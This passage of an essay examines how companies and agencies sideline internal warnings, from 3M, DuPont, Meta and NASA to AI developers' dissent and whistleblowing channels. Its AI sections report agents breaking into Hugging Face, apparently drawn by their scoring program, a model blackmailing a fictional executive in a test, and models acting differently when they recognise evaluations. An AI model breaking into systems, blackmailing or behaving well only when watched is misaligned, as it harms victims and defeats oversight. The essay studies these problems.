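Her measurements still had an effect. In May 1998, 3M reported her blood-bank results to the Environmental Protection Agency without telling her. It said it had seen no ill effects in its workers but did not mention the animal tests from the 1970s. In May 2000, under pressure from the agency, 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. An executive called the discovery in blood banks a "complete surprise".

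3M paid a $1.5 million penalty in 2006, without admitting wrongdoing, after the agency accused it of repeatedly failing to report promptly. When ProPublica asked about Hansen's account, a 3M spokesman said the company's approach had evolved along with the science and society's expectations. That is partly true, since much of the research linking PFOS to disease dates from after 2000. But 3M had evidence in the 1970s that could have prompted such research, and the university scientists best placed to do it were asking for help.

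### DuPont's data and 69,000 neighbours

3M's strongest reassurance was that its factory workers, who had far more PFOS in their blood than anyone else, seemed healthy. The company had plenty of data on them. PFAS Project's *3M knew about the dangers of PFOA and PFOS decades ago* (2018) describes a study of employees in Belgium and Alabama who had given blood in three rounds. Such data can show how a chemical builds up, but they reveal much less about rare diseases.

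Suppose a cancer normally affects 1 person in 1,000 over ten years, and a chemical doubles the risk. In a factory with 500 exposed workers, we would expect one case in ten years instead of half a case, and there is about a 37% chance of seeing none. If none appeared, the company could truthfully announce that it had found no cancers of this type among its most exposed workers. Among 69,000 exposed people, we would expect 138 cases instead of 69. Chance would typically move the expected 69 by about 8, so the increase would be hard to miss.

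Researchers got a group of that size because of DuPont, which bought PFOA, another of 3M's fluorine compounds, to make Teflon. DuPont called it C8, after its eight carbon atoms. In 1981, 3M told DuPont that PFOA might cause eye defects in unborn rats. DuPont moved women out of the Teflon area of its plant near Parkersburg, West Virginia, and looked at seven births to women who had worked there. Two of the babies had eye defects. 3M later attributed the rats' defects to how technicians had cut the tissue, and seven births can't establish a cause, but they were a good reason to look at more. In 1984, DuPont found PFOA in the tap water of nearby communities and did not tell the people drinking it.

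In 1998 a West Virginia farmer told a lawyer, Robert Bilott, that water from a DuPont site seemed to be killing his cows. Bilott sued DuPont, obtained tens of thousands of its internal documents, and sent many of them to regulators in 2001. A second lawsuit, on behalf of people whose water contained PFOA, ended in a settlement that set up an unusual way to decide whether the chemical had harmed them.

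Lawyers for both sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, who became known as the C8 Science Panel. With money from the settlement, a health project surveyed about 69,000 residents in 2005 and 2006 and took blood from nearly all of them, paying each person up to $400. A typical participant had about 28 parts per billion of PFOA in their blood, compared with roughly 4 nationally. The panel estimated how much PFOA people had taken in over the years and checked whether those with higher exposure had more disease.

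In 2011 and 2012 the panel reported a "probable link" between PFOA and six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, thyroid disease, ulcerative colitis, high cholesterol and high blood pressure in pregnancy. The term meant that a link was more likely than not. The panel found no probable link for most of the other diseases it examined, including type 2 diabetes.

Both sides had agreed to the consequences before they knew the results, so neither could ask for more evidence after seeing an unwelcome answer. DuPont could not dispute in court that PFOA was capable of causing the six linked conditions in these residents, and the residents gave up their claims over diseases the panel did not link to it. But the panel finished its work only 28 years after DuPont found PFOA in the tap water, and it might never have existed if the farmer had not found a lawyer willing to sue.

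### A week without Facebook

In 2020 Meta ran an experiment with the research company Nielsen, known as Project Mercury, in which a randomly selected group of people deactivated their Facebook accounts for a week. According to Meta's own summary, which the World Happiness Report (2026) quotes from court documents, these people reported feeling less depressed, anxious and lonely, and comparing themselves with others less. Meta stopped the project and did not publish the result.

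The study became public in November 2025, when American school districts suing Meta and other platforms described it in *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025). The districts allege that Meta buried evidence of harm and then told Congress it could not quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. One employee had compared Meta to tobacco companies "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves". Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025) reports that Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed.

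Stone's objection concerns expectation effects. People who leave Facebook know they have left, and if they already believe it is bad for them, they may report feeling better whether or not it was harming them. Legal Reader quotes Stone as saying that Meta designed the study to overcome this problem, began with a pilot to see if it could, and ended the study because the pilot failed. According to Fast Company, the filing shows that some employees disputed that bad publicity about the company had influenced the findings.

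Meta's point about method is valid, because researchers can't give people a placebo version of Facebook the way they can give patients a dummy pill in a drug trial. But the same objection applies to every experiment in which people knowingly give up social media. If it is enough to dismiss Project Mercury, a dissenting researcher at Meta could never have produced a satisfactory experiment of this type. The company could have published the pilot along with its objection and let other researchers judge how serious the problem was.

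Meta did cooperate with outside academics on a much larger experiment in the same year. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared people who stayed off Facebook for the six weeks before the 2020 election with people who stayed off for only the first of those weeks. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations, a small effect that would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The psychologist Chris Ferguson told Reason (2025) that the questions were not clinically validated measures of depression or anxiety, and that the run-up to an election reveals little about ordinary use. Fewer than 1% of the people invited completed the study.

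A small average effect can still matter when a product has very many users. Suppose 10 million of 100 million users have scores bad enough to count as depressed. If everyone's score improved by 0.060 standard deviations, about 1 million of them would no longer meet that definition, though none of them could show that Facebook had been the reason they met it before.

Other experiments suggest larger effects, though researchers disagree about how to combine them. Ferguson pooled 27 studies and found an average effect close to zero. The World Happiness Report's chapter on social media, which argues that the platforms are unsafe for teenagers, cites a reanalysis of the same studies. In that reanalysis, breaks of less than a week made people feel worse and longer breaks made them feel better. The chapter also argues that someone who quits alone loses touch with friends who stay, so an experiment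 on individuals may miss what would happen if everyone quit. *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms* (2026) grew out of a paper arguing that small effects in experiments are compatible with large ones in real life.

In 2026 a federal judge refused to end a related case by the states before trial. The *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* made no finding on which of Meta's statements, if any, were deceptive, because neither side had identified them. Arundel (2026) reported in *3 things districts need to know* that on August 26 Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to 52 states and territories and to give parents stronger controls. Meta's *An Open Letter to TikTok and YouTube* (2026) presents the agreement as building on the company's long-standing efforts to support teenagers. Documents covered in Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm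 Critic Haidt* suggest a less cooperative attitude to research. According to these documents, Meta had rebuffed internal efforts to study teenagers' health and set a goal of getting academics to "disavow" a prominent critic, Jonathan Haidt.

### How long correction took

| Internal finding | Public learns of it | Correction | Years from finding to correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats press a lever for nicotine (1982) | 1994 | Philip Morris accepts that smoking is addictive (1999) | 17 |
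| PFOS in the public's blood (1970s) | 2000 | 3M announces it will stop making PFOS (2000) | More than 20 |
| PFOA in tap water (1984) | About 2001 | The C8 Science Panel completes its findings (2012) | 28 |
| People feel better after a week without Facebook (2020) | 2025 | Meta agrees to change its products for teenagers (2026) | 6 |

The corrections differ in kind, and Meta still disputes what its study found. The shorter delay at Meta may also be partly luck, since lawsuits over teenagers' mental health gave lawyers access to its files. In all four cases, outsiders learned of the internal work through lawyers, regulators or Congress, and none of the companies chose to publish it at the time.

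### AI harms that are visible, diffuse or still to come

Some AI harms are about as easy to observe as the Challenger disaster. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the victim noticed within days, and OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents about a week after the peak. A safety researcher who had warned of this could point to a date, a list of servers and a company that was harmed.

Other harms are diffuse. Chatbots may make some lonely people lonelier, leave junior programmers with weaker skills, or make officials a little more willing to accept a wrong answer. No single event would reveal any of these harms, and each has other possible causes, so a researcher who worries about them has weaker evidence. The researcher also has fewer rules to invoke, because these harms fall well outside the thresholds in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

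AI developers hold most of the evidence about how their products affect users. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations containing explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Nobody outside the company could have counted them. But the figure doesn't show whether ChatGPT made these people better or worse, because people in distress may turn to a chatbot for help. To find out, researchers would need a comparison group, which becomes harder to assemble as more people use AI. PFAS researchers face the same problem now that nearly everyone has the chemicals in their blood.

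OpenAI has published some uncomfortable research of this kind. In 2025 it and the MIT Media Lab reported on a four-week trial with 981 people, in which those who used ChatGPT more also tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and conversation, but participants chose how long to use it, so the trial can't show whether heavy use caused loneliness or loneliness caused heavy use. Critics can at least examine the trial, whereas Meta left its own inconclusive pilot unpublished.

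The harms that worry many safety staff most, such as a pandemic that an AI model helped to cause, have not happened. DeNoble's rat experiments and Hansen's blood tests at least measured something that was already happening. A researcher who warns about a future catastrophe has to rely on evaluations and on an argument that a model's behaviour in a test predicts what it would do outside one.

### When a model recognises a test

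That argument is weaker if the model can tell that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would pass and then behave differently in real use. This can happen without the model plotting anything, because training may have taught it to be especially careful in situations that resemble a test.

Suppose staff think there is a 10% chance that a new model tends to sabotage its users' work. They have a test that catches 90% of such models and never raises a false alarm. If the model passes, the chance falls to about 1%. Now suppose that a model with this tendency recognises the test 80% of the time, and behaves well whenever it does. The test then catches only 18% of such models, and a pass lowers the chance from 10% to only about 8%.

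In early 2026, Anthropic gave Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, access to an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on the model's abilities and risks, Apollo found no flagrant misbehaviour in preliminary testing, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo concluded that it could not learn much about the model's real tendencies without substantial further experiments, and gave no formal assessment.

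Test recognition also makes alarming results easier to dismiss. If a model blackmails a fictional executive in a test, a manager can reply that the model recognised that the executive was fictional and was playing along. This resembles Meta's objection to Project Mercury, whose participants also knew they were in an experiment. The manager may be right, but a safety researcher then can't use the test to show either that the model is safe or that it is dangerous, which helps whichever side doesn't carry the burden of proof.

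Researchers can recover some of the evidence by building tests from real tasks, which give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, and by examining the model's internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic identified patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that appeared when it recognized a test. When researchers suppressed those patterns, the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some tests, which suggests that recognizing tests had been improving its results. The method is imperfect because suppressing a pattern may also change other things about the model.

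A model that recognises a test does not always behave well, either. The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew that a program was scoring them, and they broke in largely because they were interested in the scorer.

### Evidence that only insiders can read

Even when good evidence exists, safety staff may be unable to show it to anyone. For example, when Anthropic redacted METR's estimate of the company's rate of progress, it withheld most of the most informative evidence to avoid helping its competitors speed up.

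This reason is more respectable than the ones DeNoble heard. If the evidence includes methods by which AI speeds up AI research, publishing it could hasten what METR was warning about. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) favour much more openness but accept a version of this argument. They note that if a developer revealed a large shift of computing power towards internal use, its competitors might feel they had to speed up too.

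The reason is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect its commercial secrets. A reader who sees only the redacted report can't tell how much each motive contributed, but METR's staff can. This is an important difference from 3M, where Taves and Guy could only guess at what the company knew. METR read the evidence, published its conclusion, and disclosed that most of the best material was missing. The public has to trust METR's judgement, but it doesn't have to rely on Anthropic's alone.

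An Anthropic researcher who thinks the company is moving too fast is in a more awkward position, because the most persuasive facts may be ones the company has withheld. Outside the company, the researcher can then say only that the evidence is worrying. Charnock and colleagues suggest partial solutions, such as publishing ratios instead of raw figures, releasing some details after a short delay, and giving the most sensitive ones to auditors or regulators. A ratio could show that models now do twice as much of the research as six months ago without revealing how. Charnock and colleagues concede that developers will still be reluctant to disclose practices that would merely make them look bad.

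Models that a company uses only internally are the hardest for outsiders to judge. Charnock and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting on them. They want developers to disclose how long such models work without human direction, how much of their work a human expert reviews, and their scores on tests of whether they can tell they are being evaluated. Safety staff presumably know some of this already. If the company published it regularly, staff could cite it in an argument without revealing a secret.

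### Evidence that tobacco and chemical scientists lacked

Despite these difficulties, a safety researcher at an AI developer has some large advantages over Hansen and DeNoble. AI systems can record almost everything they do. Hansen spent more than a year tracing the source of the PFOS, while METR's assessors could read the agents' own messages and reasoning in six days. A log can also preserve a record of what happened when something went wrong, whereas a cancer patient's PFOS level may have fallen by the time of diagnosis.

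A log is useful only if someone keeps it and the right people can read it. OpenAI's security team accidentally wiped the agents' first message board, and Philip Morris's managers deliberately removed DeNoble's data. The difference may not matter much to a researcher who needs the record a month later. Models' written reasoning may also become less informative if training changes what the models write down.

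Outside users are another source of evidence. Taves and Guy ran out of research money, and each of Hansen's machines cost more than a car. By contrast, anyone with a subscription can test a released model and publish the results, and if the model's weights are open, they can also examine its internals. Outsiders can often check a dissenter's claim about a released model within hours. Developers' system cards also give them specific claims to test. DeNoble published a general paper in 1981 on rats injected with nicotine, but Philip Morris kept his lever-pressing results from its critics.

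Incidents can also reveal a danger before it causes its worst harm. Bommasani and colleagues recommend systems for reporting harmful events after release because, they argue, even perfectly designed safety policies can't prevent all of them. Such reports work well for break-ins and dangerous answers, which someone is likely to notice, but badly for diffuse harms. A person who becomes slightly more isolated over two years has nothing to report and, if AI contributed, may never suspect it.

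For diffuse harms, the developer could create the comparison group that PFAS researchers lack by releasing a new feature to a random half of its users and comparing the two halves after three months. The spread of Facebook through American universities between 2004 and 2006 created a similar comparison by accident. According to the World Happiness Report, one study found that symptoms of mental illness rose soon after the site reached each campus. Technology companies routinely run randomised comparisons to find out what keeps people using a product, so a safety team could ask them to measure loneliness or sleep as well. Project Mercury is a warning about what may happen next, because the company would own the result. The team would be in a much stronger position if managers agreed in advance to publish the result and to act if it crossed a stated level, as DuPont did with the C8 Science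 Panel.

Some of this work has to happen before a release. Hansen could prove that her instruments were clean only because people in China and elsewhere had kept old blood samples for unrelated reasons. Safety staff can save earlier versions of a model and survey users before a feature reaches them. They can do both without anyone agreeing that the feature is dangerous, but they can't do the survey once everyone has the feature.

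## Warnings that never reach the person who decides

A specialist can have good evidence and object clearly but still not influence a decision, because the person who makes it never learns that anyone objected. This can happen even when nobody means to hide anything. People at one level of an organisation argue, settle on a recommendation and pass only that upwards. The person at the top sees agreement and has little reason to ask about a dispute.

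### What the launch officials heard

NASA approved each shuttle launch through four levels. For the boosters, these were, from bottom to top, Thiokol, the Marshall Space Flight Center, the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, and NASA headquarters.

At about five in the morning on launch day, Stanley Reinartz of Marshall told his centre's director that Thiokol had raised a concern about the weather and that they had resolved it. He did not tell Houston or headquarters. He testified that he thought the matter belonged at his level and had been settled there. Marshall reported that the boosters were ready. Launch control then announced that it had polled "the technical community" and had its consensus to proceed, according to The Public's Radio.

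A month later, William Rogers, chairman of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, asked the launch director, the director of the Kennedy Space Center and two top shuttle executives whether they had known of Thiokol's objections. All four said no. The commission concluded that the people who made the decision did not know about Thiokol's written advice against launching below 53°F, or that its engineers still opposed the launch after their managers had changed sides. It thought they were "highly unlikely" to have launched if they had known all the facts.

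We can't test that judgement. Marshall's managers had heard the engineers and went ahead, and the officials above them, if told, might have deferred to Marshall. But those officials could at least have asked the engineers what worried them.

The objection was lost at Thiokol as well as at Marshall. When Thiokol's managers came back on the line after their private discussion, they gave the company's new position without mentioning that the engineers disagreed. Brian Russell did not speak up either when Reinartz asked for other views. He told The Public's Radio that this is what he feels most guilty about, and that he wishes he had said, "There's a dissenting view here."

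That sentence might have mattered, because the people at Marshall had heard the engineers argue earlier in the evening but could assume the engineers had changed their minds during the break. To correct them, Russell would have had to contradict his own executives in front of their most important customer. His words might also have gone no further than Marshall, as the original objection did.

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer who opposed the Challenger launch, said in 1987 that he could have done nothing more, because he had been talking to people with the power to stop it. They did have that power, but so did people above them, and he had no way of knowing that his objections would not reach those people. Dissenters seldom see the summary of the discussion that someone else writes afterwards.

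The same omission nearly misled the investigation. At the commission's first public hearing, Judson Lovingood of Marshall testified that Thiokol had recommended going ahead, which was true of its final position. Four days later, in a closed hearing, Lawrence Mulloy said that everyone had concluded the temperature was not a problem. Allan McDonald of Thiokol happened to be in the room and interrupted to say that the company had advised against the launch in writing.

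### Columbia, after NASA had changed the procedure

After Challenger, NASA fixed the route for warnings that had failed by changing its launch procedure so that contractors' objections would reach the launch team. But in January 2003, the important decisions about Columbia came after launch, when a different group of managers had to judge whether foam had damaged the wing.

Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, wrote an email saying that the decision not to seek pictures of the wing was wrong and bordered on irresponsible. He showed it to colleagues but did not send it, and later explained that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command. At their meeting, managers also heard a short, reassuring oral summary of the contractor's damage analysis. One of the analysis slides showed, near the bottom, that the piece of foam was about 1,920 cubic inches, while the tests had used pieces of 3 cubic inches.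 The foam was about 640 times as large as the test pieces, which was a good reason to distrust the result.

According to The Public's Radio, the investigators partly blamed "organizational barriers" that blocked safety information and stifled differences of opinion. The change made after Challenger may well have worked for launches, but it applied only to the launch decision, and warnings can come up before other decisions too. OpenAI has the same problem if its release procedure doesn't cover research models that are still being tested.

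### NASA's formal dissent

After the Columbia accident, the investigation board recommended an independent technical authority, and NASA set up two separate lines of management. Programme managers are responsible for the mission, including its cost and schedule. Technical authorities for engineering, safety and health are responsible for standards and do not report to the programme. Both lines lead to NASA's chief, the Administrator. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* explains that when people in different lines disagree, the issue goes to the next level of management in both lines, so a programme manager can't settle it alone.

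At NASA, anyone on a team can start a formal dissent, and the technical authorities guide it through the system. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* (the agency dropped that name in 2020) sets three conditions: the disagreement must have a sound rationale, the dissenter must judge it important enough for higher management to review, and the dissenter must specifically ask NASA to record and resolve it. The process excludes anyone who would do things differently "but can live with it."

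The procedure then works as follows:

1. The two sides write down the facts they agree on, their positions and reasons, and what each recommends.
2. They present this together to the next level of management, and notify managers at least two levels above the original decision.
3. Management decides and gives the dissenter the decision in writing.
4. A dissenter who is still dissatisfied can appeal upwards, according to NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) as far as the Administrator.

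The joint paper is probably the most useful part, because nobody can then tell their superiors that the decision was unanimous. The two-level rule also matters, because in 1986 a notice sent two levels above Marshall would have reached NASA headquarters.

In 2006, NASA's chief engineer and chief safety officer both declined to recommend launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam could still break off parts of the fuel tank that NASA had not redesigned. They recorded their objections on the flight's readiness certificate. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, heard the objections and decided to launch, reasoning that if foam damaged the shuttle, the crew could shelter on the International Space Station until a rescue. His plan addressed their concern about the crew but not their concern about losing the shuttle. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

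Griffin might have been wrong even though the flight was safe. But he knew who disagreed and why, unlike the officials who launched Challenger. The case tells us less about junior staff, since the dissenters were two of the most senior people in the agency. NASA itself says in its slides that numerous dissents have led to safer decisions, and it promises that people can raise them without retribution. But Russell, who has been speaking to NASA's managers about Challenger since 2025, says that people there still face pressure to launch and that "no one wants to be the one to stand up".

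### The nuclear regulator's panels

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear power plants, has a procedure called a differing professional opinion. Any employee can file one, normally after trying to resolve the matter informally. The employee writes down the agency's position, how their view differs, and what could happen if the agency ignores it. A small panel that was not involved in the original decision reviews the case, and the employee proposes candidates for one of its seats. The panel reports to a senior manager, who must answer in writing, and the employee can appeal.

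At NASA, the dispute goes to managers who may care about the same schedule. At the nuclear regulator, it goes to a panel that has less at stake and must examine the technical argument.

Michael Peck used the procedure in July 2013. He had been the agency's senior inspector at Diablo Canyon, a nuclear plant in California, and he argued that it should not keep running until its owner showed that important equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults, as its licence required. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Strictly speaking, Peck was heard and overruled, because people with the authority to answer him gave him a reasoned answer. But the answer took 14 months, and the plant ran throughout.

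Fear of retaliation persists. In a 2018 internal study of reprisals against agency staff who raise differing views, some of those staff believed that doing so had hurt their careers. Such beliefs are hard to verify, since a manager can always give another reason for a poor appraisal, but they are enough to discourage others from raising their own views.

The agency also has a lighter procedure called non-concurrence. An employee whose job includes signing off on a document can refuse and write down why. Those reasons and a reply then go with the document to the person who has to approve it. This directly addresses the failure in the Challenger case, because the objection stays attached to the recommendation.

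### The channels at AI developers

All five main American developers have some way for staff to report concerns, but only OpenAI and Anthropic have published a dedicated policy. Details for the others come mainly from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which drew on public documents and a survey of the companies.

| Developer | Anonymous reports | Route to the board | Answer to the person reporting | Ban on retaliation |
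|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes, with anonymous replies | Compliance staff can pass a safety concern to the board's safety committee | Notice that the review has ended, with no deadline | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes, for suspected breaches of its safety framework | Quarterly updates on all such reports, and prompt notice of serious confirmed ones | No deadline | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | No public commitment to two-way anonymous contact | A separate channel for complaints about executives | Little detail | Yes, in Google's code of conduct |
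| Meta | Yes, in a procedure still under development | None described; reports go to a governance team and two senior managers | No deadline | Yes, in its code of conduct |
| xAI | No public policy | No public policy | No public policy | Yes, according to its 2025 survey answers |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates misconduct from safety concerns and handles them differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and give an update within 30 calendar days. An investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, compliance staff consult subject experts and check whether "the right decision makers" have enough information. They can then send the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board committee, or conclude that the right people have already considered it. OpenAI says this process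 is not a formal investigation.

That check addresses the right problem and, if it works, should catch an objection that someone left out of a summary. But an employee can't insist on reaching the board committee, and the experts the compliance staff consult may be the people who dismissed the objection earlier. A tester who thinks a safeguard is too weak would normally be raising a safety concern, so the deadlines wouldn't apply unless the tester could show that someone had broken a rule on purpose.

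Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lets staff choose who receives a report, and at least one of the options is an executive who doesn't answer to the person running the policy. If the report is about that person, the options must include a board member. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI insiders who want to report risks, points out that Anthropic's published procedure covers only suspected breaches of the framework. Anthropic also has a broader internal policy, which is unpublished. A researcher who thinks the company is following its framework but that the framework is inadequate may therefore have to use another channel.

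Anthropic has another route that might help this researcher more. When its experts draft a risk report, the company asks staff for criticism, and that feedback goes with the report to the chief executive, then to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted final report, so many people could notice if an important objection were missing.

### How the policies score

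The Future of Life Institute scored each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items, using an international standard for whistleblowing systems, EU law and some of its own criteria for AI. It averaged the scores within five groups of items, such as protections and investigations, and then averaged the five results. A company got 0 on any item for which there was no information.

| Developer | July 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
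|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.4 | 4.7 | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.5 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Meta | 2.4 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| xAI | 2.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The earlier scores come from two editions of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025). The first edition also gave the international standard a score of 8.35. Most of the companies' scores have risen, but some of the rise may only reflect fuller answers to the survey, since missing answers count as zero.

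The scores are also too rough for differences of a few tenths between companies to mean much. OpenAI got full marks for acknowledging reports within seven days and giving feedback within three months, but its policy promises these only for reports of misconduct. It got 0 for two-way anonymous contact, which the policy does offer. If we correct all three marks to reflect what the policy offers someone with a safety concern, OpenAI's score falls from 5.4 to about 4.8.

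No company scored above 0 for measuring whether its reporting system works, such as by tracking how many reports it receives and how often people suffer retaliation. AIWI's *AI Companies* also lists no developer that publishes outcomes, though it isn't a fully independent check because AIWI supported the institute's research. Companies can publish figures on their reporting systems, as Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do every year.

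A wider comparison suggests that companies could adopt better procedures now. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 safety frameworks on governance, which covers who decides and who checks, and the median was 20%. A company that matched its best peer on every point would score 75%. This gap was larger than in any other part of the frameworks, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from older industries without waiting for new science.

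### Following one objection upwards

Suppose an AI developer uses a procedure like OpenAI's, and one of its testers has five days to find out whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. The model answers 22 of 40 difficult laboratory questions correctly, or 55%. The company treats 60% as a warning sign. The tester thinks better prompting would probably push the score above 60% and asks for ten more working days.

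1. **Tester to team lead.** The lead reports a score of 55%, below the warning level. This leaves out the tester's view that 55% is a minimum.
2. **Team lead to the capabilities report.** The report combines this score with dozens of others and concludes that the model has not reached the High threshold. It has a place for results but none for requests, so the ten days disappear.
3. **Report to the advisory group.** A member who has spoken to the tester raises the doubt, but most of the group is satisfied. It recommends release without mentioning the disagreement.
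4. **Advisory group to the chief executive.** The chief executive reads a clear recommendation and approves the release.
5. **Chief executive to the board committee.** The committee receives the decision and the recommendation, which agree with each other.

Every summary is accurate and nobody has lied. The chief executive hasn't overruled the tester either, because the objection never arrived.

If a tester's objection must pass through four handovers to reach the chief executive, and it survives each one 80% of the time, it gets there only about 41% of the time (0.8⁴). If the tester can also use a separate channel that works half the time, the chance that at least one route succeeds rises to about 70%, assuming the routes fail independently. The second route adds much less if the same manager can block both, which is why NASA's separate line of technical authority is valuable.

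The tester has one advantage over Boisjoly. OpenAI employees can ask to see a summary of the test results and the advisory group's recommendation, so the tester could discover that the objection was missing. This helps only if the summary is available before the release. The problem is worse for models that a company uses internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers of its most capable model at the time finished their work after staff across the company had begun using it, so any objections from them would have come too late to affect the decision to give staff access.

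Companies could fix most of this by including a section in the recommendation itself for unresolved objections, written in the objectors' own words. Anthropic comes closest, though its policy doesn't specify whether the chief executive receives the original criticism or a summary. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) goes further, proposing that a possible government-run AI project have a channel that must resolve concerns as well as record them. A representative would argue the case so that the dissenter could stay anonymous. This would protect a tester in a large team, but in a team of three, everyone would probably guess who had objected.

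### Delay and ritual

The cases above give only limited support to the worry that formal dissent will slow everything down. Managers might reasonably fear that if any tester can start a review, a company with a release every two weeks could spend most of its time on reviews. But Discovery launched in the month NASA had planned, and Diablo Canyon kept generating electricity while the panel considered Peck's argument.

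But the reviews can be very slow, which may be the more serious problem for an AI developer. At the pace Google set in autumn 2026, a company would release about 35 models during a review as long as Peck's, and two even during a 30-day review. A developer would need to answer an objection within days, or agree to hold the release while it investigated.

Dissent can also become a ritual, in which managers ask for objections, hear none and feel reassured. Reinartz's question at the end of the teleconference had this effect, and so did the launch poll the next morning. One rejected filing can't show that the nuclear regulator's procedure is a ritual, because the panel may have been right. To find out, we would need to know how often filings change a decision, and AI developers don't publish that either. In some companies the figures would be small enough to identify people, but publishing a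 total over several years would avoid most of that risk.

NASA's strict conditions keep out trivial complaints, but they may also exclude the tester in the example, who isn't certain that the model is dangerous and might accept the release. Non-concurrence suits this person better. The tester would refuse to sign the capabilities report and attach a paragraph explaining why 55% is probably too low. The chief executive could read it in a minute and still release the model that day. Non-concurrence would work only if testers were required to sign the report.

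## Reassignment, exclusion and dismissal

A company that doesn't want to answer an objection can instead move the person who raised it to other work, cut off the information or resources they need, dissolve their team, or dismiss them. Any of these is retaliation if the company does it because the employee raised a concern. But managers can also have ordinary reasons, such as a reorganisation, a smaller budget, or a dissenter who did break the rules.

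### What each method does

Reassigned specialists keep their salary, and often their title, but no longer attend the meetings where managers make the decision they objected to. Colleagues may not be sure whether the move was a punishment. The US Supreme Court held in *Burlington Northern v. White* (2006) that a reassignment can be retaliation if it might deter a reasonable worker from complaining. A railway had taken Sheila White off a forklift and given her harder, dirtier work on the tracks at the same pay after she complained of sex discrimination.

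A company can keep an employee in their job but cut off their means of gathering evidence. At 3M, Kris Hansen's boss restricted her to experiments that a supervisor requested. An AI developer could easily do the same by withdrawing a researcher's access to training records or refusing requests for computing time, and most colleagues would never notice. When the researcher next objected, a manager could accurately say that no data supported the objection.

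Dissolving a team affects everyone in it, so any one member will find it hard to show that the company singled them out. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a typical sequence at technology companies, in which executives lose enthusiasm for a safety team, its funding dwindles, some members speak out, and the company breaks up the team while announcing that its work is now everyone's responsibility. Facebook broke up its civic integrity team, where Frances Haugen worked, after the 2020 election. Spreading specialists around can help if it puts them closer to the people building the product, but is less likely to help if they then report to managers whose main job is to release it.

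Dismissal cuts off the person's access to evidence at once, and every colleague hears about it. It also has drawbacks for the company. A dismissed employee has a clear event to challenge in court and is free to talk, within the limits of any exit contract. Colleagues will try to work out what the person did wrong, and if the company doesn't tell them, they may avoid anything similar.

### McDonald and Boisjoly after they testified

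Allan McDonald and Roger Boisjoly both gave the Presidential Commission evidence that embarrassed Thiokol. In May 1986 they told the commission that the company had since pushed them aside. McDonald had lost most of his responsibilities and believed Thiokol wanted to keep him away from NASA. Boisjoly was also shut out of dealings with the agency. The commission's chairman, William Rogers, was angry and said the company should have been promoting such people. Thiokol denied punishing the two men and described the changes as part of a reorganisation.

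Edward Markey, a congressman from Massachusetts, then introduced a resolution that threatened to bar Thiokol from future NASA contracts. The company relented, put McDonald in charge of redesigning the joint and made him a vice-president. The shuttle flew again with the new boosters in September 1988.

The threat worked partly because Thiokol depended heavily on one government customer. McDonald had also testified before a national commission, so anyone could see how soon his demotion followed. And Thiokol needed a redesign that NASA and the public would trust, so McDonald was a sensible choice to lead it because he had opposed the launch.

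Boisjoly did much worse. Colleagues shunned him, in a part of Utah where many families depended on Thiokol. Congress could press the company to restore an engineer's responsibilities, but it could not make his colleagues trust him again. He suffered from depression and headaches, went on sick leave that summer, and left Thiokol. He sued the company, but a federal judge dismissed his claims in 1988. The same year, the American Association for the Advancement of Science gave him its award for scientific freedom and responsibility. He went on to work as a forensic engineer and lecture on ethics.

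### How often people who report wrongdoing suffer for it

Published rates of retaliation vary widely, mainly because researchers count different people and different kinds of harm. The best-known figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Of the named employees who had exposed a fraud, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them to quit or significantly changed their responsibilities.

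The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed government staff in 2010 and found a much lower figure. In surveys of workers across the economy by the Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American association for corporate ethics staff, the figure rose from 22% in 2013 to 44% in 2017 and 79% in 2020.

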